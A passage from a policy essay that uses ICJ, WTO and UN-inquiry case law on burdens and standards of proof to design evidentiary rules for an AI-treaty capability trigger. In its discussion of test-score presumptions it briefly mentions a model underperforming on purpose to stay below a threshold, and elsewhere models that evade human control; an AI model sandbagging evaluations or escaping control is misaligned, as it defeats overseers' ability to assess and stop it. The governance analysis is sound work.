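The Appellate Body wrote in the shirts case that, once a party has raised a presumption, "the burden then shifts to the other party". Many lawyers object to this phrase because they think the legal burden of proof stays throughout with the party that made the claim, and only the practical pressure to answer moves. Some scholars call that pressure the tactical burden. Unlike a burden of production, which is a duty under the rules, a tactical burden allows a party to stay silent if it accepts a higher risk of losing.

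The two sides in the Myanmar genocide case argued over this distinction in January 2026. The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during a military operation in 2017. A Myanmar minister told the ICJ that The Gambia had "failed to meet its burden of proof", according to Reuters' *Myanmar tells World Court Gambia has not proven Rohingya genocide case*. Myanmar's team also complained that The Gambia was trying to reverse that burden. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) rejects three versions of this complaint.

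The Gambia listed "indicators" of an intent to destroy the group, such as extreme brutality and sexual violence. Myanmar said that these created a presumption it would have to overturn. Just Security replies that they were evidence, which Myanmar could choose whether to contest. Myanmar also said that it did not have to prove another reasonable explanation for its conduct, because The Gambia had to show that genocidal intent was the only one. Myanmar was right about the law, but the judges were more likely to find that The Gambia had proved this if nobody offered them a believable alternative. Finally, Myanmar complained that it was being made to disprove the reports of a UN fact-finding mission, which relied on anonymous witnesses. Just Security argues that the judges would assess the reports for themselves even if Myanmar said nothing.

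Myanmar argued instead that the operation was a campaign against insurgents. Philippe Sands, one of The Gambia's lawyers, told the judges that Myanmar "merely asserts" this motive, according to The New York Times' *Myanmar: World Court hears groundbreaking genocide case* (2026). On 19 November the judges rejected the defence and found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026).

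The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has one paragraph on the burden of proof and 25 on whether other inferences could explain Myanmar's conduct, according to its contents list. This is a rough sign that the second question was harder. Klamberg (2026) finds in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed on the test for intent but disagreed about which inferences the evidence permitted. Klamberg wants courts to check whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation. The applicant would still bear the legal burden, but a bare assertion from the respondent would count for very little.

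The distinction between the two burdens affects the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the party bearing the legal burden then loses. In 1999, a WTO panel in a dispute over Section 301 of the US Trade Act said that it would give the respondent the benefit of the doubt in that situation. This fits the shirts case if "rebutting" a presumption means only restoring enough doubt, not proving the opposite.

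A treaty that merely "shifts" the burden to the developer would leave open who prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose an inspectorate reports that a model can break into secure networks, and the developer produces an equally careful study in which the model fails to do so. Under the Section 301 panel's approach, training would continue. If the drafters want training to stop in that case, they need to write that the developer must prove the capability is absent.

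### When the other side keeps the records

The International Court of Justice has accepted that the party making a claim doesn't always have to prove every part of it. Its 2010 judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* concerned the treatment of a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested in 1995 and expelled in 1996. Guinea claimed, among other things, that officials had not told Diallo of his right to contact his consulate. The Court held that the burden of proof depends on the type of fact at issue.

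It is very hard to prove that an official never said something, whereas a public authority that followed the proper procedure can usually produce documents to show it. The Court therefore did not require Guinea to prove the omission. The Congolese government said that officials had informed Diallo orally, but it produced no evidence, and the Court found against it. The Court did require Guinea to prove its separate claim that Diallo had received death threats in detention, which Guinea failed to do.

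The judges limited the exception by recognizing that a missing document does not always mean that the authority skipped the step, because some steps normally leave no written record and records may disappear over time. *Diallo* is also consistent with *EC – Sardines*, because the Congolese authorities had a duty to follow certain procedures as well as better access to the information. The question was whether they had followed those procedures.

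Many facts about AI training are of this kind, such as whether a developer ran the required tests on a given version of the model and whether it reported the results on time. *Diallo* supports making the developer prove these things from its own records, or making its government do so, since states would be the parties to the treaty. The treaty should list which records developers must create and how long they must keep them, so that a missing record can count as evidence that the developer didn't comply.

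*Diallo* is much harder to extend to the capability itself. The Congolese officials knew whether they had spoken to Diallo about his consulate. A developer can hold every weight and log and still not know what its model can do, because nobody can tell that by reading the files. If inspectors can run the model, they may learn as much as the developer or more. The case for shifting the burden is therefore strong for the developer's conduct but weaker for the model's abilities.

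### Three places to put the burden

A treaty could leave the burden of proof on the inspecting body, place it on the developer, or use a test score to create a presumption that the threshold was crossed. The table compares what would happen to a training run under each rule.

| State of the evidence | Body must prove presence | Developer must prove absence | High score raises a presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
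| Nobody has tested the model | Continues | Halts | Continues |
| Low score, other evidence unclear | Continues | Halts | Continues |
| High score, no answer from the developer | Halts if the score is convincing by itself | Halts | Halts |
| High score, and the answer leaves real doubt | Continues | Halts | Depends on how the treaty words the presumption |

Under the ordinary rule, the inspecting body would have to prove that a model has the dangerous ability. Governments worried about false halts would probably prefer this rule, but it rewards developers for not testing, since a developer that never tests for an ability creates no evidence of it. The body would therefore need the power to test models itself, and the treaty would need to require developers to test too. Drawing an adverse inference from missing results would remove some of the benefit of not testing.

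**The developer would have to prove that the threshold was not crossed.** This would give developers good reason to test thoroughly and share results, but they would also choose which results to show. No international court would adopt this rule by default. The ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof in a genocide case between Croatia and Serbia, and in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute over river pollution, it held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden. States can still agree to reverse it in a treaty, but they would then have to decide what evidence could meet the burden, since a low test score alone would not.

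**A defined score raises a presumption.** A capability treaty would name a test and a score, and any model above that score would be presumed to have the capability unless the developer showed otherwise. The EU's AI Act already does something similar with training compute. The treaty rule would follow the same sequence as the shirts case, except that governments would agree in advance on what counts as a prima facie case, so they would have one less thing to argue about when a rival's model came up for review.

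Suppose the test has 50 hacking tasks, the threshold is 60%, and a model solves 34 tasks, or 68%. The developer then shows that 14 of the solved tasks had their solutions in the training data. On the remaining 36 tasks, the model solved 20, or about 56%. If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the developer has probably met that burden, and the body must now prove the capability from all the evidence. American federal courts generally treat presumptions in civil cases this way. If the presumption also shifted the burden of proof, the developer must persuade the council that the capability is absent. A score four points below the threshold would be unlikely to persuade it, so training would stop.

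The lighter version seems easier for rival governments to accept, because a flawed test couldn't halt a company that had exposed the flaw. The heavier version is better at preventing missed triggers. Under either version, a score below the line should not create a presumption of safety, because developers would know the line and could train a model to fall just short of it, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. The body should still be able to prove the capability in other ways, and it would need to keep the test tasks secret and replace them regularly.

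These cases best support combining a presumption with a *Diallo*-style duty to produce records. The developer would have to answer for its own conduct and explain a high score. The body would still bear the burden of proving what the model can do, and that burden would be heavier the more certainty the treaty required.

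## Does a graver finding need stronger proof?

At the International Court of Justice, a graver accusation needs stronger proof. The judges followed this rule for decades before they stated it explicitly, and in November 2026 they disagreed about how to apply it in the first judgment to find that a state had committed genocide. The Court's reasons for the rule apply poorly to trigger findings, but an AI treaty could easily adopt it anyway, because few findings sound graver than one that a machine could kill millions of people.

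### Suggestive but not conclusive

In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker flying the American flag, near Kuwait. The following April a mine badly damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, in the Persian Gulf. Each time, the United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iran sued in the *Oil Platforms* case. The United States pleaded self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked first.

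The United States had fairly good evidence about the mine. Other mines moored in the same waters had serial numbers matching those of mines aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian ship that American forces had caught laying mines the previous September. In its 2003 judgment the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It held that the United States had not proved an Iranian attack in either incident, although Iran's claim failed on other grounds.

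The Court did not explain what standard the American evidence had failed to meet, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected in a separate opinion. The judges agreed, she wrote, that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be in the evidence", but that gave governments little idea of what would satisfy the Court. She thought the Court, as the UN's main court, should make clear which standard applies to which kind of fact. Judge Thomas Buergenthal also complained, asking whether "sufficient" evidence had to be preponderant, convincing, overwhelming or beyond reasonable doubt.

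### Srebrenica and the other killings

Genocide consists of certain acts, such as killing or seriously harming people, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Bosnia accused Serbia of committing genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Bosnia argued that because it was alleging a breach of a treaty, the judges needed only to find the claim more likely true than not. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt.

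In paragraph 209 of its 2007 judgment, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state, citing its first case, *Corfu Channel*. The judges had to be "fully convinced" both that someone had committed genocide and that the acts were attributable to Serbia. For the lesser claims that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (paragraph 210). This standard seems slightly lower, but the Court did not say by how much.

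Only the evidence about Srebrenica met the standard for genocide. Bosnian Serb forces took the town in July 1995 and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. By 2007 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had tried two officers, Radislav Krstić and Vidoje Blagojević, over the massacre. In both trials the judges heard defence lawyers cross-examine witnesses and concluded that the massacre was genocide. The ICJ treated the tribunal's findings as "highly persuasive" and adopted even its conclusion that the intent to destroy the group formed only after the town had fallen.

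The Court also found "overwhelming evidence" of massive killings elsewhere in Bosnia, including in detention camps, but it was not convinced that the killers intended to destroy the group. The tribunal had convicted nobody of genocide for those events. Bosnia argued that the pattern of atrocities across the country revealed the intent. The Court replied that a pattern could prove intent only if nothing else could explain it, and that much of this pattern could also be explained by ethnic cleansing, the violent removal of a group from an area.

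Even for Srebrenica, Bosnia could not prove that Serbia itself had committed the genocide. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the evidence did not show that it had directed the massacre. Bosnia's complicity claim also failed, because it had not established "beyond any doubt" that Serbia kept up its aid while clearly aware that genocide was about to happen. Yet the Court found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. That duty arose as soon as Serbia learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk, so Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia knew genocide was about to happen.

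### Expulsion, punishment and money

In 2015, the Court clarified the test for genocidal intent in Croatia's case against Serbia. The two governments disagreed about what the 2007 judgment meant by a pattern that could point only to genocide. Read literally, that wording would let any alternative explanation defeat the claim, however far-fetched. The Court answered that genocidal intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the conduct, so a far-fetched alternative doesn't defeat the claim.

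Croatia still lost, by fifteen votes to two. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed many Croats, but it found that their aim in most places was to drive Croats out and create an ethnically uniform Serb territory. In Vukovar, which fell after a long siege, it found that the captors had meant to punish prisoners as enemies. Croatia alleged 12,500 deaths in a targeted population of roughly 1.7 million, which the Court considered too few to suggest that the attackers had used their opportunities to destroy the group. The Court unanimously rejected Serbia's counterclaim about a Croatian offensive in 1995.

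The Court accepts weaker proof once it has found a state responsible and is deciding how much the state owes. In 2005 it found Uganda responsible for invading the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for abuses there, and in 2022 it fixed the compensation in *Armed Activities*. It said that responsibility requires a higher standard of proof than reparation, and that reparation "calls for some flexibility". Congo claimed that 180,000 civilians had died. The evidence couldn't support a precise number, so the Court settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000 and awarded a single sum for all harm to people. For Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, the Court required Uganda to show that a particular injury was not its fault.

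Even under this looser standard, Congo received only $325 million of the more than $11 billion it had asked for. But the standard let the judges award something for harm they knew had happened and could not measure. Under a stricter one, they might have been unable to award anything.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia's case concerned the "clearance operations" that Myanmar's army began in August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group had attacked police and army posts. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide that cites the judgment paragraph by paragraph, the Court accepted that at least 10,000 people died, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh, and the operations wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

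The Court kept the "fully conclusive" standard in paragraph 80, and this limited its findings. The Gambia alleged four kinds of genocidal act. The Court accepted three of them (killing, serious harm, and living conditions meant to destroy the group) but held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved the fourth, measures to prevent births. It also rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private citizens to commit genocide.

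Intent was the hardest question. No written order to destroy the Rohingya settled it, so the majority had to infer the intent from what the army did and from the background to the operations. The International Court of Justice grouped the relevant factors under four headings:

- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement
- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages and people, and the settlement of other communities on land that Rohingya had lived on
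- acts that strike at the foundations of a group, such as sexual violence and attacks on children
- the scale and systematic nature of the operations.

The attention to context was new. Theilen (2026), in *Kontext Als Absicht*, points out that in Croatia's case the Court had seen "no need to enter into a debate" about the political and historical origins of events. Such background can make an ambiguous act easier to interpret. An army may burn a village to keep insurgents from using it, but that explanation is less convincing if the state has refused the villagers citizenship for decades and the commander has spoken of them with hatred.

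The judges then asked whether any other reasonable explanation remained. Myanmar said that it had been fighting terrorists. The majority did not doubt that the armed group had carried out attacks, but it considered much of the army's conduct "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". In the second part of *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the law scholar Marko Milanovic adds that the army already had most of its victims in its power when it killed them. Few of the deaths could therefore be explained as combat casualties.

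Philippe Sands, for The Gambia, told the judges that a counter-terror motive could lie behind some of the Myanmar army's actions while a genocidal intent "also existed and prevailed", as The National's *Rohingya targeted for destruction* (2026) reported. The Court accepted the principle that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims, though it must still be the only reasonable inference. A commander who wants both to defeat insurgents and to destroy their ethnic group commits genocide if he acts on the second aim.

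Six judges dissented: Vice-President Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the evidence, much as the Court had found in Croatia's case. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they reached this view even assuming that everything the UN's investigators reported was true.

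The majority counted the displacement of the Rohingya as part of the context that pointed to genocide, while the dissenters regarded it as a rival explanation. Some of the evidence fits both views. A government that burns villages and settles other people on the land may have wanted the owners gone, whether dead or alive. Attacks on people who were already fleeing are harder to explain if expulsion was the only aim, though the attackers might have wanted to punish them.

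The vote is awkward for the test because, to find that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference, nine judges had to conclude that explanations six of their colleagues found reasonable were not. The Court decides by simple majority, whereas many criminal juries must be unanimous or nearly so. A treaty council with a strict standard and a bare majority rule could halt training over the objections of almost half its members, and the losing government would keep citing those objections.

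### The dispute over the standard

Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, warns that debates about the Court's approach conflate three questions: how convinced the judges must be, when they may infer intent from conduct, and what intent means. A court could be more lenient on any one of these without changing its approach to the others. For example, it could find that commanders intended a result if they knew it would follow, but still require conclusive proof that they knew.

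Judge Hilary Charlesworth voted with the majority but invited the Court to move away from requiring "fully conclusive" evidence, which it declined to do. She treated this high standard as specific to genocide, which would mean that the same massacre needs stronger proof to be found a genocide than to be found a war crime. Milanovic thinks the standard applies equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity, since the Court has never confined it to genocide.

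Milanovic also argues that the standard is, in practice, proof beyond reasonable doubt. On this reading, the Court avoided the phrase in its earlier genocide cases because it belongs to criminal trials. Myanmar's lawyers made the same comparison at the January hearings, and The Gambia accepted that a higher standard than usual applied. If the two standards are the same, a state that may have to pay compensation gets the protection that criminal law gives a person who may go to prison. Bosnia objected to this in its own case, and its objection is still the best argument for a lower standard. Another argument is that a government controls far more of the evidence than most criminal defendants do.

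Several features of the Court's work support keeping the high standard. States can't appeal its judgments, and a finding of genocide will damage a country's reputation for generations. The Court has no way to enforce its rulings beyond reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council, as ABC News noted, so much of a judgment's force depends on whether other governments believe it. Most states can choose whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and fewer would do so if it condemned them on doubtful evidence.

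Critics feared that the two tests together made genocide almost impossible to prove. In May 2026 Opinio Juris wrote that a finding against Myanmar would be a "genuine jurisprudential rupture". The Court later made that finding. Milanovic identifies one clear departure from earlier case law, on the duty to prevent genocide. The Court barely changed the wording of its strict tests for proof and intent, but its assessment of the evidence was "substantially more flexible" than before. The dissenters complained that the majority had followed the old cases in form but undermined them in practice. Milanovic sees some truth in that description, but regards the majority's approach as legitimate on the whole.

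The figures give the dissenters some support. The Court found at least 10,000 deaths, about 1% of a Rohingya population that most estimates put at around a million. The deaths Croatia alleged were about 0.7% of the population it said Serb forces had targeted, and the Court treated that as evidence against genocide. A death toll can't settle intent, and the Court had other evidence about Myanmar, particularly on context. Still, a lawyer who relied on the 2015 judgment would probably have expected Myanmar to win.

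The source of the evidence may partly explain this. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court worked from the judgments of a criminal tribunal and had a strong incentive not to contradict them. In the Myanmar case, it relied mainly on UN investigators, so it had to draw its own conclusions about intent. *Fully conclusive* had a narrower meaning when another court had already examined the witnesses and ruled on the charge.

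Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, think that the new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention. If almost every campaign of mass expulsion can count as genocide, governments may take the finding less seriously. The objection has force, but it is partly about the definition of genocide, so a court could answer it by defining the intent more precisely without changing the standard of proof.

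Klamberg offers a more practical remedy. The court would first check whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, then ask whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Forced displacement might pass the first step and fail the second, because an army can expel most of a group while trying to destroy part of it. The method wouldn't have guaranteed agreement on Myanmar, but it would have required both sides to say at which step they disagreed.

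### Blame and danger

A charge of genocide is grave in the sense that a mistaken finding would do great harm to the accused state. The killing is usually over by the time the Court rules, so a judgment can't prevent the deaths at issue, though it can help survivors and may deter others. It therefore makes sense for the Court to worry most about condemning an innocent state.

A trigger finding need not blame anyone. A developer can train a dangerous model by accident while obeying every rule, and the finding would record only what the model can do. The harm also lies in the future, so the worse the capability, the more harm a missed trigger could do. A false halt wastes time and money, but a body can lift it after better tests. The body may have no way to reverse the escape of a model that nobody can control.

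If a treaty body copied the Court's rule and required stronger proof for graver findings, it would perversely act sooner against the lesser danger. For example, a treaty might have one trigger for models that can run large-scale fraud and another for models that can evade human control. The body would then need less proof to act against the models that can run fraud.

In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords held that courts deciding whether to take a child into care should judge allegations of abuse on the ordinary balance of probabilities, however grave the allegation. Some earlier decisions had suggested that more serious allegations needed more convincing evidence. Lady Hale observed that the consequences of a mistake were "serious either way", because a court might break up a harmless family or return a child to an abuser. Child protection is closer to an AI trigger than a genocide case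 is, because it aims to prevent harm and either kind of error can be severe.

*Re B* also distinguished the gravity of an allegation from its improbability, which lawyers often confuse. In Lady Hale's example, an animal on a lawn in London's Regent's Park is more likely to be a dog than a lion, but if it is beside the open door of the zoo's lion enclosure, it may well be a lion. A claim that an ordinary chatbot can design a pathogen needs a good deal of evidence because it is unlikely. The same claim about the successor to a model that nearly crossed the threshold is much less surprising, so it needs less evidence to reach the same confidence.

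In the Bosnian judgment, the duty to prevent genocide is a better model than paragraph 209. A state had to act once it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk, well before any court could be fully convinced that genocide was under way. Here the gravity of the crime was a reason to act on less certainty. The comparison is imperfect because the Court assessed Serbia's duty twelve years later, when everyone knew that the massacre had happened. A treaty body would have to recognise the risk without that knowledge, and it would sometimes halt training unnecessarily.

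Governments would reasonably object that a halt is grave for them too, since it could cost a country billions and give an advantage to a rival that was cheating. That is a good reason to require firmer evidence for a long, general halt than for a two-week stop for tests, but not to require firmer evidence when the danger is more severe. The ICJ rarely has to distinguish the severity of the measure from the severity of the danger, because the worst charges it hears are also the ones that damage a state most.

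The Court's rule fits well for findings under an AI treaty that would accuse a state. An inspectorate that says a government hid a data centre, or told a company to train its model to fail the tests, is alleging bad faith, and sanctions might follow. The treaty should separate that charge from the question of capability. Otherwise a government could contest the accusation for months, under a very high standard, while the training run continued. Keeping intent out of the trigger would also remove the element on which the Court split nine to six.

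The "only reasonable inference" test would be too strict for capability itself, because test results nearly always have another reasonable explanation, such as leaked answers, an unusually helpful prompt or a badly designed task. Klamberg's two steps would be more useful. If a developer shows that the training data contained solutions to a hacking test, the body should still ask whether memorisation rules out the ability to hack. A model may have seen a third of the answers and still be able to break into the remaining systems unaided.

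## What can an inquiry conclude without a court's powers?

United Nations inquiries make findings about massacres, torture and persecution with much weaker powers than a court. A commission of inquiry can't summon a witness, order a ministry to hand over its files, or enter a country whose government refuses it visas. Most commissions therefore require less certainty than a court would, and present their findings as reasons for others to act. An AI inspectorate would be in a similar position if a government shut it out of a data centre.

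### Why inquiries settled on "reasonable grounds"

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which supports the missions, publishes the standard handbook, *Commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions on international human rights* (2015). OHCHR explains that commissions don't have to establish guilt as courts do, so they don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most have used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe", and a few have used the balance of probabilities. Each commission chooses its own standard, and OHCHR accepts that the choice may depend on how much information the commission can obtain.

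A government that closes its borders leaves a commission with thinner evidence, so under a fixed high standard, governments could reliably avoid adverse findings by keeping investigators out. But if a commission lowers its standard when evidence is thin, a finding about a closed country is less certain than the same finding about an open one, and few newspaper readers will know. OHCHR tells commissions to name their standard and explain it in their reports.

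The commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, made a finding when it had a "reliable body of information, consistent with other material", that would give "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" reason to believe that an incident had happened. The UN mission on Myanmar, which reported in 2018, used a similar definition but specified that the information be primary, such as eyewitness accounts, and sufficient for a prudent person to reach a reasonable conclusion.

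Much of both definitions concerns the evidence, not how convinced the commission is. A strong hunch would not satisfy them, nor would a single dramatic but uncorroborated testimony. The standard is still well below a court's, because the same evidence can give a prudent person reason to believe either of two incompatible accounts.

Other inquiries have worded their standards differently. The commission on Darfur, created in 2004, looked for material that "tends to show that a person may reasonably be suspected" of a crime, which is a weaker claim than that the person committed it. OHCHR lists the mission on Israel's 2010 raid on a Gaza aid flotilla as using the balance of probabilities. Yet that mission's members wanted to feel "sure of their conclusions", and English judges use the word "sure" to explain the criminal standard to juries. Negotiators who wrote "reasonable grounds" into an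 AI treaty without defining it could expect inquiries to apply similarly varied standards.

### How many sources does a finding need?

OHCHR asks investigators to judge the reliability of a source separately from the truth of what the source reports, since an honest witness can still be wrong about which army unit came to the village. Investigators should aim to find two more independent, reliable sources for each piece of information. If the first source is a reliable primary one, one more may be enough, and it can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that fit an account of torture.

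Victims of torture or sexual violence often have no second witness. Investigators then check whether the details fit what they know about the place, the alleged perpetrators and their methods, and whether the account fits a pattern of similar incidents. The method is reasonable, but it can become circular if the incidents in the pattern are supported only by one another. Investigators can also easily misjudge whether sources are independent. Two charities that interviewed the same survivor amount to one source, and a false rumour that has spread through several refugee camps can look like broad agreement.

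The North Korean inquiry shows how corroboration can protect findings when a witness proves unreliable. The government refused to let the commission in, so it heard more than 80 witnesses at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington and interviewed over 240 more in private. It concluded that the state had committed crimes against humanity. In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known witness, admitted that parts of his story about growing up in a prison camp were wrong, and North Korea demanded that the UN drop the report. Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who had chaired the commission, answered that Shin was one witness among many. The findings survived because they did not rest on his testimony. But the commission relied heavily on people who had fled, and nobody could check how typical they were.

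### A technical body that names perpetrators

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) resembles a future AI inspectorate more closely than a human rights commission does, because it has a treaty, inspectors and a network of laboratories. In 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, after Russia had blocked the renewal of an earlier joint team with the UN. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team takes up incidents in which another OPCW mission has already found that someone used, or probably used, a chemical weapon. The specialists who identify the perpetrator are therefore a different group from those who decide what happened.

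The team applies the reasonable grounds standard. In its first report, in April 2020, it concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and chlorine on 25 March. Syria denied this and refused to cooperate. Much of the evidence was physical, such as impurities in the sarin that matched what chemists would expect from ingredients in Syria's stockpile. Laboratories can repeat that kind of analysis, so it is less vulnerable than testimony to doubts about a witness's motives.

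The team also said that it was not a court or anything like one, and that it had no authority to hold individuals criminally responsible or to make a final finding that Syria had breached the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2021 the member states voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation, partly because of the team's findings. A conclusion on reasonable grounds therefore led to a penalty, but only after a separate vote by governments that were politically accountable for that decision.

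A later case put the organisation under more strain. In January 2023, after examining 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, the team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia had suggested that the scene was staged, but the team reported that it had pursued such scenarios and found nothing concrete to support them. In 2019, however, someone had leaked an internal engineering assessment from the earlier OPCW inquiry. Its author thought it more probable that people had placed the cylinders by hand. The OPCW's leadership stood by the official finding, but because the organisation had not published the disagreement itself, critics could present the leak as proof that it had something to hide.

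### Gaza, 2009 and 2025

The most famous retreat from a UN finding concerned the 2008–09 Gaza war. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal, led the four-member UN mission. Israel refused to cooperate, so the mission entered Gaza from Egypt. To make a finding, it required "sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature", a looser test than the later UN inquiry on North Korea used. It concluded that Israeli forces had deliberately attacked civilians in several incidents, including the shelling of a house that killed more than 20 members of the Samouni family.

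In April 2011 Goldstone wrote in *The Washington Post* that the report would have been different if he had known what he had since learned. He wrote that Israeli military investigations indicated that civilians "were not intentionally targeted as a matter of policy", and that the Samouni shelling apparently happened because a commander misread a drone image. The other members, Christine Chinkin, Hina Jilani and Desmond Travers, replied in *The Guardian* that nothing of substance had appeared that would change the findings. The Human Rights Council never withdrew the report.

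The three had a fair point, since much of Goldstone's new information came from an army investigating itself. But Goldstone also explained that the mission had inferred intent where it had no evidence for any other reasonable conclusion, which is a weakness in the method. When the accused side contributes nothing, any evidence it has for an innocent explanation is missing, and investigators may think they have ruled out an explanation they had no means to test. Israel is partly responsible for any mistake, because it could have shown the mission the drone image in 2009 and refused, but its refusal doesn't make the inference more reliable.

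The same difficulty arose again in a more serious case in September 2025, when a three-member UN commission chaired by Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. The commission found reasonable grounds to conclude that Israel had committed four of the five kinds of genocidal act listed in the Genocide Convention. It treated statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of intent. It also applied the International Court of Justice's demanding test and held that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the conduct of the campaign. Israel, which had not cooperated with this commission either, rejected the report as false and maintained that it was fighting Hamas in self-defence.

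It is unclear how a low standard of proof and a strict inference test fit together. The commission might establish each fact on reasonable grounds and then ask whether those facts allow any other explanation. Its conclusion would then be only as certain as the facts, however strict the inference test. Alternatively, it might need only reasonable grounds to think that a court would find no other explanation, which is much easier to satisfy. In 2010, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court held that requiring genocidal intent to be the only reasonable conclusion before issuing an arrest warrant amounts to requiring the level of proof needed at trial. A finding made on reasonable grounds can therefore be mistaken for a verdict if it uses the phrase "only reasonable inference".

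Pillay later applied the International Court of Justice's own standard as the judge chosen by The Gambia in the Myanmar case, where she joined the majority that found genocide. The Gaza finding might still fail in court. Milanovic points out at EJIL: Talk! that hostilities caused most of the deaths in Gaza, unlike those in Myanmar. This makes a military explanation harder to exclude. The Court has yet to decide South Africa's genocide case against Israel.

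### From a mission's report to a judgment

The Myanmar mission made a more limited claim than the Gaza commission. Myanmar refused it entry, so it interviewed 875 victims and witnesses elsewhere and compared their accounts with satellite images, photographs and documents. In 2018 it reported that it had enough information to justify investigating and prosecuting senior generals, "so that a competent court can determine their liability for genocide". Aksenova and Bergsmo note that earlier missions in the former Yugoslavia, Cambodia, Rwanda and Lebanon prompted the creation of courts that then gathered their own evidence.

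This time the Human Rights Council first created a body to collect evidence, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which prepares files for criminal trials. The Gambia sued Myanmar the following year and relied heavily on the mission's reports. At the hearings in January 2026, Myanmar's lawyers called the mission biased and said that its conclusions lacked the proof required for a finding of genocide, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*. Opinio Juris quotes their broadest claim, that "no reliance can be placed" on findings made to a lower standard.

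That argument treats the minimum standard a mission applied as a measure of how strong its evidence was. A student who passes an exam with a pass mark of 50 may have scored 51 or 95. Similarly, a finding of reasonable grounds means that the evidence reached a minimum, and a judge has to examine the evidence itself to see how far it exceeded that. Myanmar's better argument was that the Court should examine each report's sources, method and quality, and its investigators' access to the places concerned. The Gambia answered that Myanmar could not discredit the investigators by pointing to gaps that its own refusal to cooperate had caused.

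The Court's earlier judgments had left the question largely open. In the Bosnian case it had asked where a piece of evidence came from, what process had produced it and what kind of statement it was, and it preferred findings that had survived cross-examination. Most UN reports would do poorly on that last point. But when the Court found Uganda responsible for abuses in Congo in 2005, it had relied on a "coincidence of reports from credible sources" without explaining whether UN bodies and charities had drawn on the same underlying accounts.

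The Court discussed the two UN bodies in paragraphs 97 to 120 of the Myanmar judgment. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Court held that the mission's lower standard called for some caution, but found the mission's method rigorous and the mission more credible, on the whole, than similar sources the Court had used in past cases. The Court gave "considerable weight" to the reports of the IIMM, which had worked with the criminal standard in view. Milanovic does not consider any of this very new.

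The IIMM's material differed from an ordinary inquiry report in ways that help a judge. IIMM's *ICJ* lists what the IIMM gave both sides: nine analytical reports, 40 detailed witness statements, records of meetings with two military defectors, and an affidavit from its head, Nicholas Koumjian. The IIMM shared information only if the provider agreed and its own assessment showed that nobody would be at risk, and it blacked out identifying details where necessary. The shared material was a small part of its collection, and Myanmar argued that having so few statements undermined the earlier reports. The judges heard only three witnesses and one expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar in person, so they needed written evidence that both sides could examine.

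The Court examined events in ten villages rather than simply adopting the investigators' overall picture. Its judgment contains 39 paragraphs on three of the villages and 23 on the other seven before it discusses the features that the attacks had in common. The mission's estimate of 10,000 deaths, which it had called conservative, also met the Court's much stricter standard. The judges split over what the mission's facts proved, not whether they were true, so the mission's lower standard does not explain the split.

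This suggests that an inspectorate's early findings can survive a later challenge, but here that took eight years and a second investigation. The Court might have been more hesitant about the mission's work if the IIMM had not collected statements with criminal trials in mind. An AI inspectorate would have less time, so from the first day it should keep evidence in a form that would satisfy a stricter body, even though its own findings need only reasonable grounds. For a model, that means preserving the exact version tested, the prompts, the tools it could use and the complete logs, so that others can repeat the test.

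### What an AI inspectorate could borrow

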